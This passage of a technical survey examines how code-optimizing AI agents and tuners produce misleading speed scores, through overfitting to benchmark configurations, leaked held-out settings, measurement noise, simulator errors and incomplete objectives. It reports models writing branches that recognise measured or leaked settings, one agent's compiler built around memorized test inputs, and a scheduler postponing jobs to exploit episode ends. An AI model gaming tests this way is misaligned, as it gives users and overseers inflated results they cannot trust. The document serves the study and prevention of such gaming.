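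Another grade A kernel has no such branch. The task was *carry-less multiplication*, a form of binary multiplication used in cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a subroutine so that each thread kept a private table of 16 entries. In the measured configurations, the compiler inserted the subroutine three times per thread, and the kernel became 2.10 times as fast. The held-out configuration works with larger numbers and needs the subroutine 15 times per thread. There, the tables did not fit in the registers, the small, fast storage that a GPU gives each thread, so data spilled into slower memory. The kernel still gave correct results but ran at 0.34 times the speed of the seed. In ten rounds of written reasoning, the model never mentioned the held-out configuration.

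Searching the code for suspicious conditions would not have revealed this fault. It is also a doubtful case of gaming, because the kernel does not detect anything and so better fits the usual meaning of overfitting. Gallego gives it an A because the way the compiler expands the code makes the kernel's speed depend on the setting, but another grader who had not seen that grade chose D.

Both grade B kernels gave wrong results, for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a statistical sampling kernel with separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the three values the benchmark measured, and sent every other case to the 32-dimension version. The kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the seed, but it gave wrong results on the held-out test, which had 24 dimensions. In a cryptographic lookup task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for a second number system that the search never used, and one constant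 in that code was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion.

Gemini's wrong constant looks like an ordinary bug, because it does not seem to have saved any time. GPT-5.5 used the right constant on the same task, and its kernel was 46 times as fast as the seed on the measured configuration and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out one. The search did not reward Gemini's mistake, but could not detect it either.

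In grade D, the fault lies in the choice of method. One task sorts points on a curve into buckets and adds up each bucket. During the search the points were spread evenly across the buckets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a kernel that assigned each bucket to a single worker, which added its points one after another. In the held-out data about 38% of the points fell into one bucket, so one worker had many additions to do while most of the others had few. The speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Branching on a parameter could not have prevented this, because only the data had changed.

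The two benign cases are kernels whose held-out configuration was already running near the hardware's limit, like the wave simulation described earlier.

The failure rate therefore depends on which cases count as failures. Excluding the benign cases, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed because of a fault in the kernel. Adding the four grade C kernels, which passed only after the answer had leaked, raises the count to 18 (34%).

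### When the task description reveals the held-out setting

The grade C kernels resulted from a mistake in the benchmark. Three of the twelve cryptography task descriptions included the held-out setting. One of them, for a hashing task, named the held-out function, SHAKE128, and listed its parameters. Gemini's kernel contained a branch that checked for exactly those values and ran code written for them. The kernel was 15.7 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration, compared with 10.4 times on the measured ones.

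Gallego then ran new searches on the three tasks with three models, nine using the original descriptions and nine using descriptions with the held-out settings removed. Four kernels from the searches with the original descriptions had a special branch for the held-out setting, and all four branches disappeared when the description no longer revealed it. The counts are small, but the branches contained the leaked values, which is good evidence that they came from the descriptions.

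The effect on speed is less clear. In the hashing task, the special code was unnecessary, because all three models wrote kernels without it that ran more than ten times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration. Another task used a transform from the encryption scheme Kyber, and its held-out test changed the modulus, the number the kernel divides by to get remainders. GPT-5.5's held-out speedup on this task fell from 2.31 to 0.68 once the modulus was secret.

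Gallego takes this drop as proof that the leak had hidden a failure to generalize. But on the same task Gemini went from 0.54 to 2.17, and Claude went from wrong results to a speedup of 2.29. Across all nine pairs, seven kernels passed with the leak and eight without it. Because each cell had only one search, differences between searches could account for any of these changes.

The same caution applies to the whole study. Gallego used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and ran each model once on each task. Even if the 53 wins were independent of one another, a 95% confidence interval for the 30% failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego also repeated three of Claude's searches. In one, which had transferred well the first time, the new kernel transferred equally well. The new sumcheck kernel had the same weakness as the old one, with a held-out speedup of 0.89, but it had no branch on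 *d*. Instead, the model had tuned the arithmetic for one prime but not for the other. The carry-less multiplication search produced no win.

A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the grades, citing specific code for each decision, and Gallego reviewed them. A second language model graded 21 kernels without seeing the first model's grades and agreed on 15. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring grades, so the evidence that these failures occur is stronger than the evidence for their exact numbers.

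### How far a reused score can drift

The searches reused the same few configurations in every round. Gallego derives a limit on how misleading this can make a score, based on standard results about reusing a data set.

Suppose engineers draw *N* evaluation configurations independently at random from those that occur in real use. Each run earns a score within a range of width *B*. A candidate's measured score is its average over the *N* configurations, and its true score is its average over all real use. If someone fixes a candidate before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its measured score is too high by more than *r*:

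P(measured − true > *r*) ≤ exp(−2*Nr*² / *B*²).

Each candidate a tuner proposes depends on the results of earlier ones, so the candidates are not fixed before the benchmark's configurations are drawn. But the number of candidates it might propose is limited. If the evaluator reports only whether each candidate beat the best so far, the tuner has one possible first candidate, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and so on. (Any random choices the tuner makes can be treated as made at the start.) If the feedback totals *k* bits, where a yes-or-no answer is one bit, the tuner can reach at most 2^(*k*+1) candidates, including the one it started with. In principle, one could list them all before drawing any configurations, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one.

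The probability that at least one of them is overrated by more than *r* is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

2^(*k*+1) × exp(−2*Nr*² / *B*²).

Setting this equal to *β*, the risk of error that the engineers are willing to accept, and solving for *r* gives

*r* = *B* · √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / (2*N*) ).

So, with probability at least 1 − *β*, no candidate's true score is more than *r* below its measured score. This holds for any tuner, however it works and whatever it is designed to do.

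For a search of 10 rounds with one bit of feedback each, 3 configurations and an accepted risk of 5%, the numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 3.00 = 10.62, so *r* = *B* × √(10.62 / 6) ≈ 1.33*B*. This margin of error is wider than the range of possible scores, so the measured score provides no guarantee. To reduce the margin to 0.1*B*, the engineers would need 10.62 / (2 × 0.01) ≈ 530 configurations, plus about 35 more for each additional bit of feedback.

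Gallego's evaluator gave the models much more than one bit per round, because it reported a speed for each of three configurations. If each speed takes up 64 bits, ten rounds add up to 1,920 bits, and a margin of 0.1*B* would require about 67,000 configurations.

Feedback is only part of the problem. Three random configurations are too few to certify even a single kernel written without feedback, because the margin would still be 0.71*B*.

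The formula gives a worst case, and a real tuner may do much less damage. Gallego also proves a lower bound, so the worst case cannot be much better than the formula's value. The proof assumes *richness*, which means that real use divides evenly into *m* kinds of configuration, and that the tuner can write programs that recognize each kind and score higher or lower on it by *σ*, in any combination.

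The tuner can then inflate its score as follows. It groups the kinds into pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on the first kind and worse on the second, and asks whether this beats a neutral program. A "yes" means that the evaluation set happens to contain at least as many configurations of the first kind as of the second. After *m*/2 questions, the tuner writes a program that does well on the more common kind in each pair and badly on the other. In real use the gains and losses cancel, so the true score is the same as the neutral program's. But if *m* is at most *N*/4, the measured score is higher on average by at least

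(*σ*/8) · √(*m*/*N*).

The tuner needed only *k* = *m*/2 bits, so this grows in proportion to √(*k*/*N*), as the upper bound does for large *k*. With 48 configurations, 12 kinds and *σ* = *B*/2, the average inflation from six questions is at least about 0.03*B*. In Gallego's simulation it was 0.14*B*.

Richness is a realistic assumption for kernels, which can read their settings from memory and branch on them. The theory assumes a random sample of configurations, but Gallego's benchmark uses a fixed list of three. This makes gaming easier because the feedback shows which settings count, so the tuner does not have to infer which kinds are overrepresented.

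### Kernels tested inside a training run

In a larger study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), researchers at the company Weco AI let agents improve a kernel's speed in isolation. The held-out test was whether the kernel also sped up the training of a whole neural network. The study covered 43 KernelBench tasks and ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems on topics such as scheduling and packing. For ALE-Bench, the agents saw their scores on a few test cases, and the researchers used the full set for the final check. Three language models from late 2025 each worked for 100 steps per task, and the researchers ran every combination three times. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study with its methods.

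An optimization counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the real one. The reward hacking rate was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Most of the gains added by longer searches were only in the visible score, and some of these may have been lucky measurements.

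These rates are much higher than Gallego's 30%, but the definition of reward hacking used here also covers honest work. If a kernel takes up little of the total time, measurement noise can hide a real improvement to it, as in the tests of whole serving systems, and the researchers would then count that improvement as reward hacking. Other failures are more serious, such as a kernel that switches off the gradient calculations that training depends on. Because the researchers did not sort the failures by cause, the 73.8% is best read as the share of optimizations that brought no measurable benefit in training.

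The researchers also tested whether self-critique helps. At certain points they showed the model its earlier attempts and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, later prompts included the warning. The table gives the hacking rates, averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
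| After a step, with probability 10% | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a step, with probability 15% | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with probability 20% | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, reviewing 15% of steps lowered the rate by 17 points, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not lower it. It is hard to see why only the middle value would work, so the drop may be due to chance. Reviewing every improvement makes more sense as a method, but it lowered the rate by 19 points on KernelBench and raised it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. Self-critique did not change how the visible score was calculated, so the search still selected whatever raised that score.

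In later work from the same company, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another agent's code. The loop kept a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions scored better on data hidden from that agent. None of the selection tasks involved kernels. The researchers then gave kernel tasks to the original agent and two of its successors, and tested the resulting kernels in training runs. Over 38 combinations of kernel and network, the hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% and then 32% for the successors.

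This suggests that selecting on hidden results can lead to habits that carry over to other tasks. The evidence is thin, because the drop from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine of the 38 combinations. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused the drop, but the final agent's prompts included a reminder that a hidden test would decide the score.

### Which held-out tests keep their value

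A held-out test is informative only while the tuner can neither learn nor guess its setting. Gallego therefore advises engineers to check task descriptions for leaks. Engineers also have to keep the results from the tuner, as with hidden correctness tests.

Hiding a benchmark's setting does not stop a model from writing special code for it if the setting comes from a short public list. Only a few moduli are common in encryption schemes of Kyber's type, among them 3,329, 12,289 and 8,380,417. A model can use the published standards to write a branch for each one, even if the held-out value never leaks. This happened in the redaction experiment, where the task was to compute chains of hashes and the description no longer mentioned the held-out width of 32 bytes. GPT-5.5 still wrote special code for several widths, including 32 bytes, which is standard in a published signature scheme. It tuned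 all of them well, so the kernel was 20.8 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration.

That kernel works well for people who use the standard widths, but its held-out score doesn't show how it performs at any other width. If users need only a short list of values, the evaluator can measure all of them. A secret test is useful when there are too many real settings to measure.

Gallego proves that a large range does protect against code that recognizes individual values. Suppose a program has special code for at most *L* values, and no value has a probability greater than *μ* of being drawn. The average inflation is then at most

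2*σL* · √(*μ*/*N*).

If engineers draw 2,048 input sizes from about 100,000 equally likely ones, a program with 128 special cases can inflate its score by at most 0.018*σ* on average. With a short list of settings and an evaluation set of the same size, the inflation in simulation was about 0.14*σ*. Engineers should also avoid obvious input sizes such as powers of two. In two of the physics tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote branches for sizes such as 256 and 1,024, and the held-out tests exposed these branches only because the tests used 192 and 1,536.

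This protection does not work against code that sorts values into ranges, such as a branch for all sizes above 4,096. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack based on ranges inflated the score almost 50 times as much as one based on single values. The protection also does not help against grade D kernels, which suit the measured data without recognizing any setting. Detecting those requires a held-out test that changes something else, such as the distribution of the data or the amount of work per thread.

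*SpecBench* extends this approach to whole programs, such as databases and compilers. Its held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. Zhao and colleagues found that every leading agent could pass nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" built around a table of memorized test inputs.

The held-out test also has to measure speed, because a test of correctness alone would have passed all nine of Gallego's grade A kernels, eight of which were slower than the seed. Searching the code for branches on particular values is a quick first check, but it misses faults like the one in the carry-less multiplication kernel. Gallego also recommends publishing the cause of each failure along with the failure rate, since the rate alone doesn't separate gaming from hardware limits and leaves out kernels that passed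 because of a leak.

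## Choosing the best of many noisy measurements

A tuner can report a false gain even when its correctness test, clock and workload are all sound. Run times vary a little between runs, and the tuner keeps the candidate with the best measurement. That candidate's score is probably due in part to luck, which will not carry over to real use. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse* or the *optimizer's curse*. It can occur even if no candidate exploits anything and the tuner does not learn from its scores, although repeated feedback can inflate the scores further.

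### How far the best score overstates

Suppose a tuner tests 100 database settings once each. Every setting actually handles 1,000 transactions per second, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, or 50 transactions per second. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws are 5.015 standard deviations apart on average. The distribution is symmetric, so the highest draw is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning setting therefore appears to handle about 1,125 transactions per second, 12.5% more than its true rate, although it is no better than the other 99.

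The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. The figures for 3 and 10 candidates come from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler, who coined the term "optimizer's curse". Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces them.

| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | With 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8% |
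| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% |
| 6,000 | about 3.7 | about 18.5% |

The noise doesn't have to be normal. Let *m* be a candidate's measured score and *v* its true value, and suppose each measurement is right on average. Call the candidate with the highest measurement *w* and the one that is truly best *b*. Then *m*(*w*) is at least *m*(*b*), and *v*(*w*) is at most *v*(*b*), so

*m*(*w*) − *v*(*w*) ≥ *m*(*b*) − *v*(*b*).

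The right-hand side averages zero because *b* is the best candidate regardless of the measurements. The winner's error on the left therefore averages zero or more.

Equally good candidates are the worst case. If the candidates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. If the true values have a standard deviation of *s* and the independent measurement errors one of *e*, both normally distributed, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

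*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

With 100 candidates and *s* and *e* both at 5%, the winner appears 17.7% better than average but is actually 8.9% better. If the true values vary by only 1%, it appears 12.8% better but is actually 0.5% better. The tuner was right to pick the highest score in both cases. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the error is in the overly optimistic estimate, not the decision.

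Noise leads to worse decisions when a tuner keeps editing one program and accepts every edit that seems to help. If an edit makes the program 5% worse and the comparison has a 5% error, the edit passes 16% of the time, and when it passes it appears to be a 2.6% improvement on average. In Hu and Tang's study of language models that rewrite their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of new versions after the first rewrite were better than the one they would replace. If all the proposals are slightly harmful in their model, a loop that tests each round on fresh data can produce steadily worse versions while every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

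Averaging 25 runs of each candidate would cut 5% noise to 1%, and the overstatement in the first example to 2.5%, but it would take 2,500 runs. Testing each candidate once and then running the winner 25 more times would take only 125. The new runs were not used to choose the winner, so their average has no upward bias.

How much the winner's curse matters depends on the machine. In *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark for kernel optimization, timing the same code again changed the result by only 0.2%, and moving selected kernels to new cloud machines changed their speedups by a median of about 1%, so the effect there is tiny. Measurements were noisier on the shared AI accelerator in Chun's *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026). For one of three kernels, repeated runs of the same program within minutes typically differed by 8.5%, and by as much as 12.6%. Chun suspects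 the cause was a variable delay between the starts of the chip's two halves, which the contest's first evaluator included in the time.

With a later evaluator, Chun's agents accepted an edit only after 5 to 11 paired comparisons with the current best kernel. A useless edit still passes each such test about 7% to 9% of the time. The agents ran 174 tests, so even if no edit had helped, a dozen or more would have passed. Chun therefore also required an estimated gain of at least 0.5%.

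### Errors that repetition does not remove

Some errors are the same in every run, as with the untimed streams in the CUDA-L1 project. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) compared GCC's O2 optimization level with the more aggressive O3 on twelve SPEC programs. They varied the size of the environment variables (text settings that an operating system hands to every program) and the order in which the linker joins the compiled files, neither of which ought to matter.

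For a program called perlbench, O3's speedup over O2 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 depending on the link order. For another, lbm, changing only the size of the environment variables turned a 12% slowdown into a 9% speedup. The operating system loads these variables into memory ahead of the program's stack, where the program keeps its local variables. Longer environment variables move the stack, which changes how the data line up with the processor's caches and buffers. Fixing the stack's position removed the effect for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment variables elsewhere in memory.

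A measured run time therefore has three parts:

measured time = true time + bias of the test setup + random noise.

Averaging reduces only the noise. If the bias is 8 milliseconds and the noise in a single run is 5, averaging 100 runs cuts the noise to 0.5 milliseconds but leaves the bias at 8. Mytkowicz and colleagues ran every setup five times and got narrow confidence intervals around contradictory results.

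This is a problem for a tuner that generates code, because each candidate has its own memory layout and so its own bias. The tuner will tend to pick a candidate with a lucky layout, just as it tends to pick one with a lucky reading, but rerunning the benchmark doesn't remove the layout's advantage. The speedup is real on the test machine but may not carry over to another. For example, the best link order for perlbench on a Pentium 4 was not the best one on a Core 2.

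The remedy is to vary the setup deliberately. Mytkowicz and colleagues measured perlbench in 484 combinations of link order and environment size, and estimated O3's speedup at 1.007 ± 0.003. At three runs per combination, this method takes too many runs to use on every candidate in a search, but it is feasible for a finalist. It also corrects only for details that someone thought to vary. None of the 133 research papers they surveyed dealt adequately with measurement bias, and the median speedup in the papers that reported one was 10%, small enough that such a bias could have produced it.

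### Settings that are unstable in themselves

Freischuetz and colleagues built TUNA, a sampling method for tuners that run in the cloud, after measuring how much noise slows a search. They tuned a PostgreSQL database on dedicated machines and added artificial noise to the scores. Averaged over 100 searches, the tuner needed 100 trials with 5% noise to reach the performance it reached in 40 without noise, so it was 2.5 times slower. With 10% noise it was 4.35 times slower.

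They then measured noise in Microsoft's Azure cloud for 68 weeks, on 43,641 virtual machines. Processor and disk speeds had standard deviations below 0.4% of the mean. The figure was 4.9% for memory bandwidth and roughly 9% to 14% for caches and operating-system calls, partly because cloud providers often don't limit how much memory and cache bandwidth each customer uses. A virtual machine that ran for the whole study did not show this spread, because it seldom moved to other hardware. Repeating a test on one cloud machine can therefore miss the variation between machines, just as repeating it in one memory layout can miss the variation between layouts.

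The researchers then ran 30 searches for good PostgreSQL settings on the TPC-C benchmark, each on its own virtual machine of the same type. Of the settings tried, 39.0% were unstable, meaning their throughput varied substantially between machines. When the researchers installed the best setting from each search on ten new machines, some lost more than 70% of their throughput. The paper is inconsistent about how many of these best settings were unstable. According to the abstract, up to 63.3% of them could lose 30% or more, which would be 19 of 30, but the description of the experiment gives 13 of 30, or 43%.

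PostgreSQL's query planner caused the losses. Noisy hardware could not explain losses that large, and the new machines were all working normally. The planner estimates how much work each way of running a query would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate. For one query in TPC-C, the two leading plans had almost the same estimate, but one took about 100 times as long to run as the other. Under some settings, slight differences between machines were enough to change which plan the planner chose. It sometimes picked the slow plan on the machines that performed badly, but always picked the fast one on those that performed well.

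An unstable setting runs at different speeds on different machines, so more careful measurement cannot find a single true speed. Suppose one handles 2,000 transactions per second on 70% of machines and 600 on the rest, an average of 1,580, while a stable setting handles 1,800 on every machine. A tuner that tests both on one randomly chosen machine has a 70% chance of preferring the unstable setting, and its measurement of 2,000 will be accurate for that machine.

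Selecting for speed may also favour fragile settings. In *DarwinGame*, Roy, Gadepally and Tiwari (2025) ran 250 random settings of Redis, an in-memory database, 1,000 times each in Amazon's cloud. Faster settings tended to vary more from run to run. The researchers attribute this to faster settings running closer to the machine's limits, where a small disturbance has a large effect. A few settings were both fast and steady, but existing tuners usually missed them and chose different settings depending on when they ran. Testing every possible setting once did not find the best one either.

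### Testing on several machines

TUNA changes the scores the optimizer receives but not the optimizer itself. It runs each new setting on one machine, then runs promising ones on three machines and then on ten. The unstable setting in the example above would look fine on a single machine 70% of the time, on all three machines 34% of the time, and on all ten 3% of the time.

If the gap between a setting's best and worst results exceeds 30% of their average, TUNA treats the setting as unstable and halves its score. Otherwise, a statistical model uses data such as processor and memory use to correct each result for noise from its machine. The optimizer receives the lowest corrected result. In the paper's example, a setting scores 500, 450 and 530 transactions per second on three machines. The gap is 16% of the average, so the setting counts as stable. The model adjusts the results to 500, 460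 and 520, and the optimizer receives 460.

Freischuetz and colleagues compared TUNA with ordinary tuning on one machine. They gave each method eight hours, then tested the winning settings on ten new machines. The table shows the average result ± standard deviation.

| Task | One machine | TUNA |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, TPC-C (transactions per second, higher is better) | 1,989 ± 205.7 | 1,925 ± 69.0 |
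| PostgreSQL, TPC-H (seconds) | 94.5 ± 1.2 | 70.3 ± 1.3 |
| PostgreSQL, a Microsoft sales workload (seconds) | 62.5 ± 1.26 | 33.2 ± 0.49 |
| NGINX web server (milliseconds, 95th percentile) | 46.6 ± 1.46 | 42.6 ± 0.82 |

On TPC-C, TUNA's settings gave about 3% less throughput on average but much steadier performance. Two of the settings from ordinary tuning did worse than PostgreSQL's defaults on the new machines, although they had scored 1,744 and 2,040 during the search. On Redis, TUNA's settings were 4.3% slower than those from ordinary tuning but never crashed, while three of the settings from ordinary tuning ran out of memory and crashed in about 30% of runs.

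The comparison gave TUNA an advantage, because it used ten machines for the same eight hours. When both methods had 500 test runs on TPC-C, ordinary tuning found settings with higher peaks but even more variation, and TUNA's average was 9.2% higher. Running every setting on all ten machines would be simpler, but TUNA needed only 206 runs to match the result that approach reached after 500. Removing the check for unstable settings raised average throughput from 2,572 to 2,810 but also increased the standard deviation tenfold.

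Roy and colleagues use a different remedy, a tournament in which several settings run side by side on one machine so that the same disturbance affects them all. The winning settings ran more than 27% faster than those chosen by existing tuners. But crowding the machine creates noise of its own. When they ran 1,000 settings together, the winner took over 2.8 times as long as the best possible setting. The runs also have to share the same conditions. Chun submitted jobs in pairs one second apart, but the two jobs often ran at different times, and their errors were uncorrelated.

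### Whether a brittle setting counts as gaming

When the winner is chosen from 100 equally good settings, its reported gain is entirely measurement error. The setting does no harm, and a few fresh measurements correct the number. Hu and Tang link the noisy loop that gets steadily worse to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. They call it "regressional Goodhart" because the search selects random error along with real quality. It is still a measurement problem, though, because nothing about the accepted candidates defeats the test.

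The measurement of a brittle setting can be accurate while the specification is too narrow, because it covers one machine and the engineers wanted a setting for all of them. The behavioural definition would count this as gaming, but it also includes ordinary overfitting, and the PostgreSQL settings seem closer to that. Their high scores came from the fast query plan. Blocking the slow plan would presumably leave their scores on good machines unchanged, so the slow plan was not the reason the search selected these settings.

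The Redis settings that crashed are closer to gaming. They used memory too aggressively, and if that also made them fast, they gained speed by giving up a safety margin that the score did not measure. The search would then have kept them because of the fault, even though this kind of optimizer does not model crashes. More measurements on the same machine might have exposed the crashes, but the tuner would have avoided such settings only if a crash also lowered the score.

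## Schedulers and configurations scored by simulators and incomplete objectives

A score can omit a requirement even if every measurement behind it is accurate, as with the Redis settings that crashed. Many tuners have a second source of error because they score candidates with a simulator or formula instead of running them on the real system during the search.

Let *M*(*c*) be what the simulator predicts for candidate *c*, and *R*(*c*) what happens when the real system uses it. The evaluator applies a formula *f* to the prediction, while the engineers would apply some fuller judgement *g* to the real outcome:

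score = *f*(*M*(*c*)), value = *g*(*R*(*c*)).

A *simulator error* is a difference between the simulator and the real system, such as a simulated machine that restarts instantly. An *omitted requirement* is a difference between the scoring formula and the intended objective, such as a formula that counts throughput and ignores lost data. Using a better simulator or testing on the real system removes only simulator errors.

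### A scheduler that put off large jobs

Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a cluster, exploited its reward during training. The reward penalized it according to the number of jobs in the system and the time they spent there. Training ran in *episodes*, simulated periods of job arrivals, and a job still waiting when an episode ended added no further penalty. Mao and colleagues found that if the end was predictable, the network learned to postpone certain large jobs until then. In real use there is no end, so some of those jobs waited indefinitely.

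An invented example shows why this improves the score. A cluster runs one job at a time. A small job that needs 5 seconds arrives every 10 seconds, and a large job that needs 20 seconds has been waiting since the start. One policy runs the large job after the first small one, which delays several small jobs, and the other never runs the large job.

| Time since the start | Total penalty if the large job runs | Total penalty if it never runs |
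|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 80 | 75 |
| 60 seconds | 85 | 90 |
| 100 seconds | 105 | 150 |

If every episode lasts 50 seconds, training favours the policy that never runs the large job.

Mao and colleagues fixed this by drawing the length of each episode from an exponential distribution. The expected time remaining is then the same however long the episode has lasted, so the network cannot wait for the end. The average length must also be long enough, because very short episodes would still reward leaving large jobs unfinished. The researchers began with short episodes, because an untrained network quickly builds up a queue it cannot clear, and then raised the average length to a few hundred job arrivals.

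The repaired reward still omits the worst-case delay. A waiting job adds the same penalty per second whether it has waited a minute or a day, so finishing 100 jobs one minute sooner offsets finishing one job 100 minutes later. Mao and colleagues suggest a large penalty for each missed deadline, or a reward based on the 90th percentile of completion times, though the percentile would still not reflect how long the slowest tenth of jobs take.

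### Training conditions that differ from real use

Decima also failed in ways that involved no exploit. Mao and colleagues trained versions of it on different workloads and tested them all on the same workload, in which a job arrived every 45 seconds on average.

| Scheduler | Average completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best hand-tuned rule | 91.2 |
| Decima, trained with a job every 45 seconds | 65.4 |
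| Decima, trained with a job every 75 seconds | 104.8 |
| Decima, trained on a mix of arrival rates | 82.3 |
| Decima, trained on the mix and given the current rate | 76.6 |

The version trained on a quieter cluster was 60% slower than the one trained at the right rate, and 15% slower than the hand-tuned rule. Training on a mix made Decima more robust but gave up much of its advantage. (Completion times varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 38 seconds, so the smaller differences are less certain.)

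Another version trained only on batches, in which all the jobs arrive at once. It learned to postpone the large jobs, which is the best way to reduce the average completion time of a batch. When jobs arrived continuously, however, this version starved the large ones, and it did worse than the hand-tuned rule once the cluster was more than 65% busy.

An error in the simulator can mislead training in the same way. On a real Spark cluster, moving a worker from one job to another takes 2 to 3 seconds because a new process has to start. Decima's simulator includes this delay. When the researchers removed it, Decima learned to move workers between jobs more readily, which would waste time on an ordinary Spark cluster. Decima's success on 25 real machines suggests that the full simulator was accurate enough for that cluster and its workload.

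Video streaming provides a larger test on real users. A video player downloads a few seconds of video at a time and picks a picture quality for each piece. Pensieve, which some of Decima's designers introduced in 2017, learned to choose the quality in a simulator that replayed recorded network speeds. Its reward was the video's bitrate (data per second) minus penalties for stalls and changes in quality. In its designers' tests, it beat the best existing methods by 12% to 25%.

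Stanford researchers then built Puffer, a free television site that randomly assigned viewers to different controllers without telling them which one they had. Its 2020 results covered 63,508 users and 38.6 years of video. Pensieve did not clearly beat a simple rule based on how much video the player has already downloaded, since it stalled slightly less often but delivered a worse picture. Part of the gap may come from the objective, because Puffer measured picture quality directly while Pensieve had trained on bitrate. The team's own controller, Fugu, worked well when trained on real viewing sessions but not when trained on an emulated network. This is stronger evidence against the emulator than Pensieve's result, because the controller's design was the same in both cases.

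Congestion control, which determines how fast a computer sends data into a network, has similar problems. In 2018 Jay and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulator, rewarding throughput and penalizing delay and lost data. The reward omitted any requirement to share the network with other people's connections, so it would not have penalized a controller for crowding them out. This omission is not evidence that the controller did so.

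Language models can now rewrite such controllers directly. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, the December sequel to their October paper on AI-driven systems research, evolved one in the network simulator NS-3. The score was

*S* = exp(throughput − 20) − queue length / 100,

with throughput in gigabits per second. The best program cut the average queue by 49% at almost the same throughput. The change that helped most was to start each new connection at a tenth of the maximum rate.

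In the simulated scenario, ten connections start within 10 milliseconds of one another and send to a receiver that is already busy, so starting slowly avoids congestion. On an idle 10-gigabit link, a one-megabyte message takes 0.8 milliseconds at full speed, but up to 8 milliseconds if the controller starts at a tenth of that speed, depending on how soon it speeds up. The scenario has no idle link, and the score does not include the delay of short messages. The new rule may still be good, but this score cannot show whether it slows ordinary traffic.

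### Database settings that risk losing data

MySQL writes each transaction to a log so that it can recover after a crash. A setting called innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit determines when the log reaches the disk. At the default value of 1, MySQL forces the log to disk before confirming the transaction to the client. At 2, it passes the log to the operating system and forces it to disk only about once a second. A power failure can then erase about a second of transactions that MySQL had already confirmed.

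Suppose a client sends transactions one after another, and each needs 0.25 milliseconds of processing and 1 millisecond for the disk. With the setting at 1, the database handles 800 transactions per second. At 2, it handles almost 4,000, but a power failure can erase up to 4,000 completed transactions. The difference in speed is smaller with many clients, because MySQL can write several transactions to disk together. The fivefold speedup is real, but the benchmark doesn't include a power failure, so the score does not reflect the risk of losing data. That risk is acceptable for a copy of the data that a company can rebuild overnight, but not for a record of payments.

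The objective in database tuning usually leaves out durability. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large Language Model Good at Database Knob Tuning?*, define it as *f*(*D*, *W*, *θ*), where *D* is the database, *W* the workload, *θ* the knob settings, and *f* a performance measure such as throughput or latency. In one prompt, they ask a language model to pick the ten knobs that matter most for throughput. With such an objective, a tuner can weaken durability if the candidate knobs include ones that affect it. OtterTune, an influential tuner from 2017, therefore lets administrators exclude knobs that could cause data loss.

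It is unclear how often published tuners have gained throughput by weakening durability. Readers cannot tell from a throughput figure alone, so researchers should also report the final value of every durability setting or state that they fixed those settings in advance.

Excluding risky knobs takes little effort, but someone has to know which ones they are. Engineers can also test the winning configuration by cutting the machine's power during a benchmark, restarting it, and checking that every transaction the database had confirmed is still there. Stopping only the database process would not reveal the problem with the value 2, because the operating system would still hold the log and write it to disk later.

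### Algorithms evolved in simulators

*Barbarians at the Gate* and its sequel, both by Berkeley researchers, argue that systems research suits AI-driven search because its results are easy to verify. Their case studies show the appeal and limits of this idea.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) study *spot instances*, spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any moment. In their example, a job needs 40 hours of computing within 60 hours. At any time, the scheduler can wait, use a spot machine, or pay full price for a guaranteed one. Each interruption adds time because the job has to be set up again on a new machine.

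The best published rule, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule. After 30 hours, for example, the job should have completed 20 of its 40 hours of work. If the job is behind, the rule uses any spot machine available, even one that may soon disappear. The evolved policies instead track how long spot machines have recently lasted and wait for a stable one if there is time.

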